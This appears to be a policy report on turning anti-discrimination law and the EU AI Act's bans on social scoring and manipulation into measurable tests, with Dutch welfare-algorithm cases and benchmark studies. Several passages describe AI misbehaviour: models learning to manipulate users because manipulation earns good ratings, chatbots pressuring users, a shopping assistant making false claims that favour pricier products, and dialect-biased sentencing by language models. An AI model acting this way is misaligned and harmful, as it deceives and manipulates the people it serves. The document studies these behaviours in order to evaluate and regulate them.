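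In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The example shows a danger of numerical tests, because an employer that fears a bad ratio may change whom it promotes without checking whether its exam is any good.

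But the opinion goes much further. It treats a disparity mainly as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination, and would let an employer defend a practice that is merely "rational, convenient, or helpful". That strains the meaning of "necessity". The focus on intent also fits poorly with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite a finding that the company had not intended to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

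Under this interpretation, impact ratios would be of little use in a case against an employer that bought a hiring tool without knowing that it disadvantaged anyone. Paired tests would remain more useful because they bear directly on disparate treatment. Group statistics would still be relevant, though. The law firm Ogletree points out that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory, and that data can also help prove intentional discrimination.

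The four-fifths rule appears to remain in place for now. The EEOC planned to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review, but the EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. Withdrawal would also deprive employers of the method courts have long accepted for showing that a hiring test is job related.

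The EEOC is also moving to stop collecting data that can reveal disparities. In July 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger companies list their employees by race and sex (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

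None of this repeals Title VII. Private individuals and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases, and courts do not have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel's interpretation. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). In June, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to many of the largest US employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

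## How can disproportionate treatment be tested?

Discrimination tests compare how a system treats different groups. Article 5(1)(c), which bans social scoring, also requires a comparison between how a system treats people and what they did. Suppose a city stops the housing benefit of everyone who returns a library book late. If every group returns books late equally often, every impact ratio is 1, but the city may still be breaking the law.

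### What counts as worse treatment?

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a score must lead to worse treatment or be capable of doing so, so an authority can act before anyone has suffered. The score does not have to be the only cause, but the AI output must play "a sufficiently important role". An evaluator could test this by giving officials the same files with high scores, low scores or no scores, and recording how often their decisions change.

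The guidelines distinguish "detrimental" treatment, which causes some harm, from "unfavourable" treatment, which only has to be worse than what others get. Selecting someone for a fraud inspection is unfavourable even if the inspector finds nothing and the person loses no money. Rewarding some people can also be unfavourable to others, because moving one family up a housing list moves another down.

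The ban covers such treatment only if it is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. In one of the European Commission's examples of disproportionate treatment, a municipality withdraws benefits from residents it considers "less trustworthy", partly because they volunteered too little, put their rubbish out on the wrong day or returned library books late. By contrast, an insurer may charge drivers more if their in-car devices record speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk.

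Under the guidelines, when an authority checks a scoring system, the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must show that the data came from a related context, that the system works as intended, and that any worse treatment is justified and proportionate. A provider with no test results is therefore in a weaker position under point (c) than under point (a), at least if the courts accept this non-binding interpretation.

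### The legal test of proportionality

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming, the Court of Justice held that a measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. Authorities must choose the least onerous of the suitable options, and the measure's disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. Lawyers usually divide this test into four steps.

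| Step | Question | What data can show | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Is the purpose lawful and worthwhile? | Whether the problem exists and how common it is | Whether the purpose is legitimate |
| Suitability | Does the treatment help to achieve it? | Whether fraud or late payment falls, compared with a control group | How much improvement is enough |
| Necessity | Would something milder work as well? | How well reminders, smaller fines or random checks work | Which alternatives the authority has to consider |
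| Balance | Is the burden too heavy for the benefit? | How many people lose out, how much and for how long | How to weigh their losses against the benefit |

The last step compares a burden with an aim, but the wording of point (c) compares treatment with behaviour. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Stopping people's housing benefit might be the only reliable way to get library books back, and a city might value its library highly, but the penalty would still be far too harsh for failing to return a book. The European Commission combines the two comparisons by using the gravity of the behaviour to judge whether the treatment is disproportionate to the aim. It also wants authorities to consider "general ethical considerations", which no dataset can supply.

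Human rights law offers more concrete factors. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, summarises how the European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state may take away someone's benefits. The court considers what share of the money the person loses, whether they acted in good faith, how the loss affects their means of subsistence, and whether the decision applies retrospectively. An evaluator can measure the share lost and the effect on subsistence from financial records, but someone usually has to read the file to judge good faith.

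### Rating acts and penalties

Criminologists have measured the gravity of acts for decades by asking the public. In a 1977 US survey, about 60,000 people rated the seriousness of crimes. A bomb that killed 20 people scored 72.1, and a child skipping school scored 0.2. An evaluator could similarly ask one panel to rate the acts that feed into a social score, and a second to rate the severity of the treatments that follow. The second panel should include people who depend on benefits, because someone who has never needed housing benefit may underestimate the effect of losing it for a month.

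The legal philosopher Andrew von Hirsch distinguished two kinds of proportionality in criminal sentencing. Ordinal proportionality requires graver crimes to get heavier sentences and equally grave crimes to get similar ones. Cardinal proportionality concerns how harsh the whole scale should be. An evaluator can check ordinal proportionality by testing whether punishments get heavier as acts get graver, but checking cardinal proportionality requires someone to decide how much punishment an act deserves.

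In this invented example, a panel rates three acts and a city's response to each from 0 to 100. The panel also says how severe a response it would accept for each act.

| Act | Gravity | The city's response | Severity | Highest severity half the panel accepts | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a library book a month late | 3 | No housing benefit for a month | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Owing €300 in local tax | 20 | No housing benefit for six weeks | 50 | 25 | 25 |
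| Hiding income to claim €8,000 in benefits | 70 | Repayment, and no housing benefit for six months | 80 | 70 | 10 |

The city passes the ordinal test because more serious acts get harsher responses. The last column shows how far each response exceeds what half the panel would accept. If an evaluator allows an excess of 30 points, only the response to the late book is disproportionate. If the limit is 20, the response to the tax debt is also disproportionate, and if it is 5, so is the response to fraud. The evaluator could instead use the severity that a quarter of the panel accepts, which would make the city look more lenient. Neither the ratings nor the AI Act determines which limit or share of the panel to use.

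A score that adds up many acts is harder to test. Suppose the city gives 2 points for each late book and stops a resident's housing benefit for a month at 50 points. One more late book would not affect the benefit of a resident with 10 points, but a resident with 49 points would lose a month's benefit. The city could reply that it was punishing the resident's whole record, so an evaluator should ask the panel to rate complete records as well as single acts. For example, a record of 25 late books would also reach 50 points, and most people would probably still consider it only a nuisance.

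Evaluators can test language models in a similar way by describing an act, asking for a penalty and then changing details that should not matter. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked several models, including GPT-4, to sentence hypothetical murderers to life imprisonment or death. The models saw only something each defendant had said. They chose death for 27.7% of defendants who spoke African American English and 22.8% of those who spoke Standard American English. The crime was the same, so its gravity cannot explain the difference. But the experiment did not test whether either penalty suited the crime, so a model that sentenced everyone to death would have shown no gap.

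### Removing unrelated data

To test the effect of data from an unrelated context, an evaluator can remove the data and see whose treatment changes. Suppose a welfare office scores 10,000 applicants, partly on their internet use, and investigates the 500 with the highest scores. The evaluator gives everyone the same value for internet use and runs the model again. If 440 of the original 500 are still in the top 500, the office investigated the other 60 because of their internet use. The evaluator should count changed decisions rather than compare average scores, which might hardly move. Even a few changed decisions may matter, because point (c) protects "certain natural persons" and sets no minimum number.

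The evaluator can also retrain the model without the data. If the new model finds just as much fraud, the office has a weak case that the data was necessary. If it finds less, the data helped with prediction but may still come from an unrelated context. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a labour agency that scores unemployed people partly on chronic illness and addiction, which the guidelines treat as having no apparent connection to whether someone should get help finding work. Both could plausibly predict how long a person stays unemployed, so predictive accuracy alone would not justify using them.

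Removing a single input from a model can give false reassurance, because other inputs may contain much the same information. If poor applicants are less likely to have an internet connection, a model without this input may reach the same decisions using income and address. Reading the list of inputs can reveal more. In Rotterdam, a welfare-fraud score used 315 variables, including caseworkers' subjective impressions of people. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that the city could have identified the system's racial and gender biases in advance by examining its categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy.

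The case of the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, shows how hard it can be to classify an input as related. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO used a risk profile to choose which of them to check. The profile, which Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) examines, used students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Distance is clearly connected to the grant, because a student who claims to live very near their parents may still live with them. It is much harder to see why vocational students should be more suspect than university students. In November 2024, the government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

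### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The best-known European case of disproportionate treatment involved a Dutch childcare subsidy. Parents received it in advance and had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's subsidy. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature on a childcare contract could be enough. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, objected that making someone repay €10,000 because they cannot justify €10 is out of all proportion (DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021)).

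This "all or nothing" rule was harshest on the poor. The subsidy covered up to 96% of costs for parents on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. If a low-income family receiving the 96% rate and a high-income family receiving the 33.3% rate each spent €8,000 on childcare and made the same mistake, the first would have to repay €7,680 and the second about €2,660.

The tax authority also labelled some parents as malicious or grossly negligent. These parents lost the right to an income-based repayment plan and had to repay the debt in 24 equal instalments, which would be €320 a month for the poorer family. A 2016 memo proposed giving the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000. The parliamentary inquiry could not establish what happened to this proposal, but Amnesty International reports that the authority used the threshold in practice. Under such a rule, only the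 poorer family would get the label, although both families had done the same thing. The authority would be inferring the gravity of the act from the size of the penalty, so testing whether the penalty was proportionate to the act would be circular.

According to the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. A random check reported in 2020 found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by that year's criteria. The figure includes cases where officials had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parents what it was, so it does not show that 94% of the parents had acted in good faith. But it is a good measure of how often an authority could meet a burden of justification like the one in the guidelines.

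From 2013, the tax authority helped choose which parents to investigate by using a model that scored applications for the risk of errors and treated not having Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022). A test of the model could have revealed this disparity, but not the "all or nothing" rule, which officials applied after the selection. Removing citizenship from the model would have made the selection fairer without reducing the repayments. An evaluator testing proportionality therefore has to follow a case from the risk score to the repayment demand.

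Past decisions would also have been a poor benchmark. In 2009 the tax authority consulted the State Advocate, a lawyer who advises the Dutch government, and he saw room to let parents keep part of the subsidy. But the authority chose to demand full repayment, and the highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld this for years. An evaluator who used the court's judgments to define "proportionate" would have approved the system. The court changed its position in October 2019, and the Venice Commission quotes its explanation that the large number of similar cases had shown how serious the consequences were. Systematic data on what happened to families might have shown this much earlier.

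### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid a similar scandal when it built Smart Check, a model that identified welfare applications for further investigation. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and past benefits, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use nationality or sex, but the city still tested for bias, with these results for the original model.

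| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants look worse off in the last row, while the other rows show the opposite. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then reweighted the cases in the training data until the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had shown a similar pattern before the city introduced the model.

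None of these measures shows whether investigating people was proportionate. The city argued that it was by comparing the model with its caseworkers, and its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, still includes the claim that a more accurate model would mean fewer unnecessary investigations. An advisory council that included welfare recipients compared the model with the size of the problem instead. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

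The pilot tested the city's argument by running Smart Check on nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. It therefore failed on suitability, so there was no need to decide how many wrongful investigations would be justified to catch one case of fraud. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000.

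Smart Check also shows a limit of comparing penalties with acts. A risk score singles people out before anyone knows whether they have done anything wrong. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, so in those cases there was no misconduct to weigh against the home visit. A deployer has to justify such checks by their purpose, how well they work and how intrusive they are. The European Commission accepts that authorities may use relevant, lawfully collected data to check whether they are paying benefits correctly.

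Amsterdam had evidence to debate, but Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Under the guidelines, an authority could ask either body to justify its system, and neither would have had a bias test to present.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

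A person's treatment can also be arbitrary because a provider could have chosen another model that was just as accurate overall but gave that person a different result. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure it by training many models on random resamples of the data with different settings. They keep the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best one, and count how many make each prediction about a person:

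conflict ratio = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of models that flag the person and n₀ is the number that do not. If 110 of 200 models flag an applicant, the ratio is 90/200, or 0.45. The ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

The researchers trained 500 models on data about defendants from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. About 48% of the defendants received conflicting predictions, and an exhaustive search of more than two million models found conflicts for 52%. One differing prediction is enough to count as a conflict, so these figures sound worse than they are. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also propose counting only people whose conflict ratio exceeds a chosen level.

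Testers must also choose the margin of accuracy within which models count as equally good. In an experiment that predicted whether Americans had jobs, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, and the researchers kept every model within 10 percentage points of it. A provider could reasonably object that a model with 68% accuracy is not an equally good alternative. A narrower margin would leave fewer models whose predictions could differ.

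Frohnapfel and colleagues base their legal argument on the Act's accuracy and transparency duties for high-risk systems, which refer to accuracy for "specific persons". The researchers do not apply this argument to social scoring, but the conflict ratio bears on whether treatment is "unjustified" under point (c). If 110 models flag an applicant and 90 do not, a deployer will struggle to explain why that applicant in particular deserved an investigation. The researchers recommend that people decide such cases, not the model alone. Caseworkers may disagree just as often, though, so an evaluator should give several of them the same files and measure their conflict ratio too.

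Treatment can be disproportionate even when the conflict ratio is low. If all 200 models flag a parent whose childcare contract lacks a signature, the ratio is 0, but the parent may still have to repay a whole year's subsidy.

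## How much legal meaning is lost in the conversion?

The case of the unsigned childcare contract shows that a test can be accurate and still miss what a court would want to know. A legal standard loses some meaning whenever an evaluator turns it into a number, and the losses fall into five main kinds.

### Five kinds of loss

An evaluator may drop an element of the legal standard altogether. Some companies train staff to spot phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords) by sending them fake phishing messages written by AI. These messages manipulate staff without their knowledge and change what they do, so a model that writes them well would score high on both propensity and efficacy. Yet the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* place such training outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant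 harm, an element that neither score includes.

A test may also leave out context that decides the case. The Commission compares two uses of software that detects customers' emotions. A company that tells its customers about the software and uses it to support them better is persuading them. A company that hides the software and offers higher prices when a customer seems most likely to buy is manipulating them. An evaluator who measured only how well the software detects emotions would give both companies the same score.

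Some legal terms require weighing several factors, but a fixed threshold applies the same balance to everyone. Suppose an evaluator counts any loss above €500 as significant harm. This excludes a €400 loss that leaves a pensioner unable to pay for heating and includes a €600 loss that a surgeon barely notices. Under the Commission's factors, a lawyer could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion in both cases.

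Exceptions are easy to overlook because they often depend on facts outside the conversation. A language-learning app might use subliminal techniques to help people learn faster. Under the Commission's reading, the app isn't manipulative if it is open about this and users freely consent. Psychologists may use similar techniques to treat a patient who has explicitly agreed. A detector of subliminal cues would flag both, as well as an online casino that hid the same cues in its games.

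A test also fixes the meaning of a word that courts continue to develop, and applies that meaning until someone rewrites the test. An evaluator who in 2023 had built a simulated average consumer with no cognitive biases would have had to rebuild it after the *Compass Banca* judgment of 2024. In *Forks Over Knives*, a paper on risk scores in criminal justice, Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2020) explain that such changes come about when a judge notices a relevant difference that others had missed and uses it to modify an old rule or create a new one.

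A test that leaves out the harm requirement or an exception flags lawful systems, and one that leaves out context can miss unlawful ones. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines. A company screening its own products can tolerate false alarms, but an authority that relied on the same test would prohibit lawful systems.

### What the main tests cover

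In this table, a test covers an element if it measures the element directly, and approximates the element if it measures a stand-in. The last row concerns US discrimination law, and the others concern Article 5.

| Test | Covers | Approximates | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting manipulative cues (a) | No element | Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Changed decisions, impaired ability to decide, harm |
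| Comparing decisions with a control group (a) | Decisions not otherwise taken | Material distortion | Impaired ability to decide, harm |
| Quizzing users about their options (a) | No element | Ability to make an informed decision | Changed decisions, harm |
| Pairing messages that differ in the user's situation (b) | No element | Exploiting a vulnerability | Changed behaviour, harm |
| Comparing effects on vulnerable people and others (b) | Changed behaviour | Vulnerability as the reason for the change | Harm |
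| Removing one kind of data (c) | Whether the data changed anyone's treatment | Use in an unrelated context | Proportionality |
| Asking a panel to rate acts and penalties (c) | No element | Disproportionate treatment | Use in an unrelated context |
| Impact ratio | Size of a group's disadvantage | Disparate impact | Business necessity, alternatives with less impact |

A provider could run all five tests for points (a) and (b) without measuring significant harm. Even running several tests together would not establish the causal link that points (a) and (b) require between their elements. The Future of Privacy Forum treats this link as a fifth condition, in addition to the four that the Commission lists for point (a).

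Suppose a chatbot uses guilt in 30% of its conversations, changes the decisions of 10% of its users and causes serious financial loss to 2%. These figures don't establish that the guilt caused the losses, because the users who lost money may be those to whom the chatbot gave honest but mistaken advice. An evaluator has to follow the same users from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the loss.

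### Can a system manipulate "purposefully"?

The table omits intent because none of these tests measures it. Point (a) bans "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which in ordinary English implies that someone has a purpose. The European Commission reads the word more broadly, to include techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. No human has to intend this. A model may learn to manipulate from training data that contains many examples of manipulation, or because manipulation earns good ratings, as Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users. The Commission accepts that the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself.

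But the Commission does not treat every manipulative output as purposeful. "Merely incidental" behaviour falls outside the ban as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Whether behaviour counts as purposeful therefore depends partly on the company's precautions. Suppose two wellness chatbots each pressure a user into exercising for hours without rest or water. One company had tested for such advice and added safeguards that usually work, while the other had done nothing. Only the second company might be breaking the law, but the two transcripts could be identical, so a test of outputs alone could not distinguish the companies.

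In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (September 2026), Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone argue that the word "purposefully" applies *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires, to a statistical process. They also object to "deploys", which makes the system sound like a strategist. In their view, this vocabulary leads authorities to look for what the system intended, when they should ask what outputs it produced and which people configured it. They would replace the phrase with "output-effect analysis".

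Lasser-Chere and colleagues are right that nobody should have to search a neural network for malice. However, the Commission's reading does not require this, and the proposed replacement would lose some of the law's meaning. Point (a) already has a separate element for effects, so "purposefully" would add nothing if it referred to effects too. The Commission would treat a chatbot that invents a medical fact by accident differently from one that has learned to frighten patients into buying a treatment, even if both changed the same number of decisions. The argument is also purely conceptual. Lasser-Chere and colleagues illustrate it with Microsoft's response to the erratic behaviour of its Bing chatbot in 2023, but acknowledge that they cannot show that different words would have led to different engineering.

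An evaluator can get some evidence of an objective aim by checking whether a behaviour follows the company's incentive. Suppose a shopping assistant makes false statements about products in 6% of its conversations. These statements look incidental if they are split evenly between favouring the more expensive product and the cheaper one, but they look like a technique if 90% favour the more expensive one, whether or not anyone planned it. An investigator would still need emails and design records to tell whether the company wanted the bias or never noticed it.

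### Comparing tests with legal experts

One way to measure how much meaning a test loses is to compare its results with lawyers' judgements of the same cases. No benchmark appears to do this for Article 5, but *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) does it for the Act's duties on high-risk systems. It tests how well language models can judge whether a system complies.

Companies rarely publish their compliance documents, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write fictional ones. The model first described systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. It then planned whether and how each system would breach one of five articles, including those on risk management and human oversight. Finally, it wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation to fit the plans. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a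 violation.

Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, assessed the excerpts. Each excerpt was rated by three of them for the probability that it complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The researchers had steered two-thirds of the excerpts towards a violation, but only 141 of the 360 ratings (39%) were 1 or 2. Either the excerpts often did not contain the planned violation, or the experts often did not consider it a violation. An evaluator who used the plans as the correct answers would therefore have tested models against answers that the experts often did not share.

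The experts agreed only moderately. Marino and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One expert tended to rate almost a point lower than the others, and another 0.6 points higher. Without those two, alpha would have been about 0.79. The experts disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which one rated 1 and the other two rated 5.

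Ten language models then rated the same excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the median expert's on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.856. The least accurate model, o3-mini, was too lenient, rating 54.2% of excerpts higher than the median expert did and 1.7% lower. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency but made its ratings match the experts' less closely on every other measure. Newer models have since overtaken all ten.

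These results show that a model can read a document much as lawyers do, which is a narrower skill than judging a product. For example, a company can describe excellent human oversight in its documents but give the overseers no time to do it. Marino and colleagues also call the benchmark a snapshot of September 2025, when courts and technical standards had not yet clarified the duties it covers.

A similar benchmark for Article 5 could show where meaning gets lost. Lawyers could rate a chatbot from its test scores alone, then after reading its conversations, and again after seeing the company's design documents and learning who uses the product. If their ratings hardly changed, the scores would have captured most of what mattered to them. If the ratings changed mainly at the last step, the scores would be missing context or intent, and scoring the conversations better would not help.

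### Disagreement sets a ceiling

Disagreement among experts limits how closely any test can match them. Suppose two lawyers judge 100 chatbots and disagree about 20 of them. A test can match only one lawyer in each of those 20 cases, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 90%.

For ratings on a scale, psychologists use a formula that gives a rough ceiling:

highest possible correlation = √[kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]

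Here ρ is the reliability of a single expert's ratings and *k* is the number of experts whose ratings the evaluator averages. If we use the alpha of 0.651 from AIReg-Bench as an estimate of ρ, the ceiling is about 0.81 for one expert and 0.92 for the average of three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.856 is fairly close to 0.92. A model that reached 0.99 would probably have learned these experts' quirks rather than more law.

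The formula treats disagreement as random error, but in law the person who disagrees may be right. Greene and colleagues point out that an experienced judge may disagree because of a small but relevant detail that the others missed. The median rating for the disputed credit-scoring excerpt was 5, so the benchmark in effect treats one expert's rating of 1 as an error. That expert may have been the only one to spot a serious flaw. The experts recorded their reasons, and an evaluator should read them before relying on the median.

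People can agree more closely on the answers to some legal questions than others. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) compares sorting requests for legal advice by subject, which usually has a clear correct answer, with preparing a court filing, where reasonable lawyers choose different strategies. Checking whether a chatbot made a false statement is more like the sorting task, but deciding whether the statement materially distorted a decision is more like preparing the filing, so evaluators should expect more disagreement about material distortion and report it.

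### How reliable are LLM judges?

Most large tests rely on LLM judges, whose agreement can look better than it is when they are looking for something rare. Suppose two judges each flag 50 of 1,000 messages as manipulative, but only 10 of the messages are the same. They still agree on 920 messages, or 92%, mainly because both passed the harmless ones. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

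κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement in this example, so κ is only 0.16.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The sample was not random, so the share may differ across the field. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a system complies with the law.

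The legal experts in AIReg-Bench would have missed all three thresholds. A threshold of 0.80 may be too strict for contested legal standards, or the standards may not yet be settled enough for a score to decide compliance. The second explanation seems more likely while no court has interpreted the standards.

Even LLM judges that agree perfectly may all be making the same mistake. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research showing that language models often replace the criteria in their instructions with their own interpretations, and confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. A judge told to look for techniques that impair informed decisions might in practice flag anything that sounds pushy. Researchers can also define the same quality inconsistently. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that tested LLM judges on the same collection of text summaries. One gave the judge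 no definition of "fluency", another used a new one, and the third added misleading wording to the original definition, so their "fluency" scores may not measure the same thing.

An automated judge's correlation with human labels may also look artificially high when the humans are very unsure. Evaluators should therefore report results for clear and borderline cases separately, as the DeepMind team did for manipulative cues.

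Errors at different stages of a test also compound. Caban gives the example of a test that loses 30% of the valid information through badly chosen tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated users and 25% through poor judging. If the losses are independent, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb. It is hard to apply because none of the benchmarks Caban examined had published enough data to estimate the loss from judging.

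### What do people consider reasonable?

Several of these standards depend on what is reasonable, including the average consumer standard, which assumes someone "reasonably" observant. In 2018 the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked some participants what was average in a range of situations, others what was ideal, and others what was reasonable. The answers for "reasonable" tended to fall between the other two, so an evaluator who measures only what most people do may not capture what people mean by the word.

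Suppose the average user spends five seconds reading a chatbot's warning, and an ideal user would spend two minutes. Based on Tobia's findings, people might expect a reasonable user to spend perhaps 20 seconds. Data on typical behaviour would set the standard too low, and expert advice on best practice would set it too high. An evaluator who wants to know what people consider reasonable has to ask them directly.

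People are also poor at predicting how others respond to pressure. In an experiment published in 2019, Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns asked participants in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search. About 97% did. Most participants who only imagined the request thought a reasonable person would refuse.

An annotator who reads a chatbot's guilt trip in a transcript doesn't feel its pressure, much like someone who only imagines being asked for something, and may conclude that any sensible user would ignore it. A judge has the same problem. An experiment that puts real people under mild pressure can therefore correct a mistake that careful legal reasoning would miss.

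### Are proxies worse than judgement?

Critics of numerical tests argue that measurement replaces the legal question with an easier one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make a version of this argument about fairness metrics. The US bar exam shows how this can happen. Kapoor and colleagues argue that it gives too much weight to legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test. A model can therefore do well on the exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. Counting manipulative phrases has the same weakness, because a provider can quickly improve the score by removing the phrases without changing the rest of the product.

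The law itself has long used proxies. British prosecutors in drink-driving cases once had to prove that alcohol had impaired the driver's ability to drive. In 1967 Parliament made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Some people drive safely above that limit and others dangerously below it, but courts can apply it to everyone in the same way. Greene and colleagues note that consistency makes the law predictable enough for people to plan their lives around it. Consistency can also be a sign of accuracy, as when several judges independently decide similar cases alike.

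Numerical measures make judgments consistent only if everyone uses the same measures. Greene and colleagues describe an Iowa defendant whose presentence report rated his risk of sexual reoffending as high on one tool and average on another. The same problem would arise if each AI provider chose its own test for manipulation.

The alcohol limit was also an unusually good proxy. Researchers in Grand Rapids, Michigan, had compared drivers who crashed with other drivers on the same roads, and found that the risk of a crash rose steeply with alcohol in the blood. Drivers who drink less to pass the test become safer. Parliament chose the threshold and kept the older offence for people who are unfit to drive despite being under the limit. By contrast, nobody has shown that a given rate of manipulative cues leads to a given amount of harm, and the evaluator or the provider usually picks the threshold.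 This is a good reason to use the tests alongside the legal standard rather than in place of it.

To make the remaining choices visible, Greene and colleagues suggest that developers document every reasonable choice they could have made, run the alternatives and report how much the results vary. An evaluator of manipulation might have three definitions of "informed", two control groups, two sets of annotators and two thresholds, which makes 24 versions of the test. If a chatbot fails 22 of them, the result hardly depends on the disputed choices. If it fails 11, the result depends on those choices, and a court may well choose differently. But if all 24 versions leave out significant harm, even unanimous results provide no evidence about that element.

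## When does a list of banned practices work better than a measured effect?

If the law bans a named practice outright, an evaluator only has to find out whether the practice occurs, without measuring harm or even changed behaviour. Drink-driving limits work this way, and so do parts of European consumer law and the newest prohibitions in the AI Act.

### When rules cost less than standards

Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so the more often similar cases arise, the more work a rule saves.

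One of Kaplow's examples is the disposal of hazardous chemicals. Thousands of businesses get rid of dry-cleaning and car fluids in much the same way, so experts can study those fluids once and write a rule for everyone. Studying and writing a rule for every chemical that a few laboratories occasionally use would be wasteful, so a general duty of care makes more sense for those chemicals.

On this reasoning, a rule is cheaper if:

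number of uses × (cost per use of the standard − cost per use of the rule) > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose it would cost €5 million to work out which manipulative messages a law should ban, €30,000 to test a chatbot's effect on people, and €2,000 to check it for the listed messages. The list would pay for itself after 179 tests. A provider that tested 15 new versions a year in each of 12 languages would run 180 tests in the first year.

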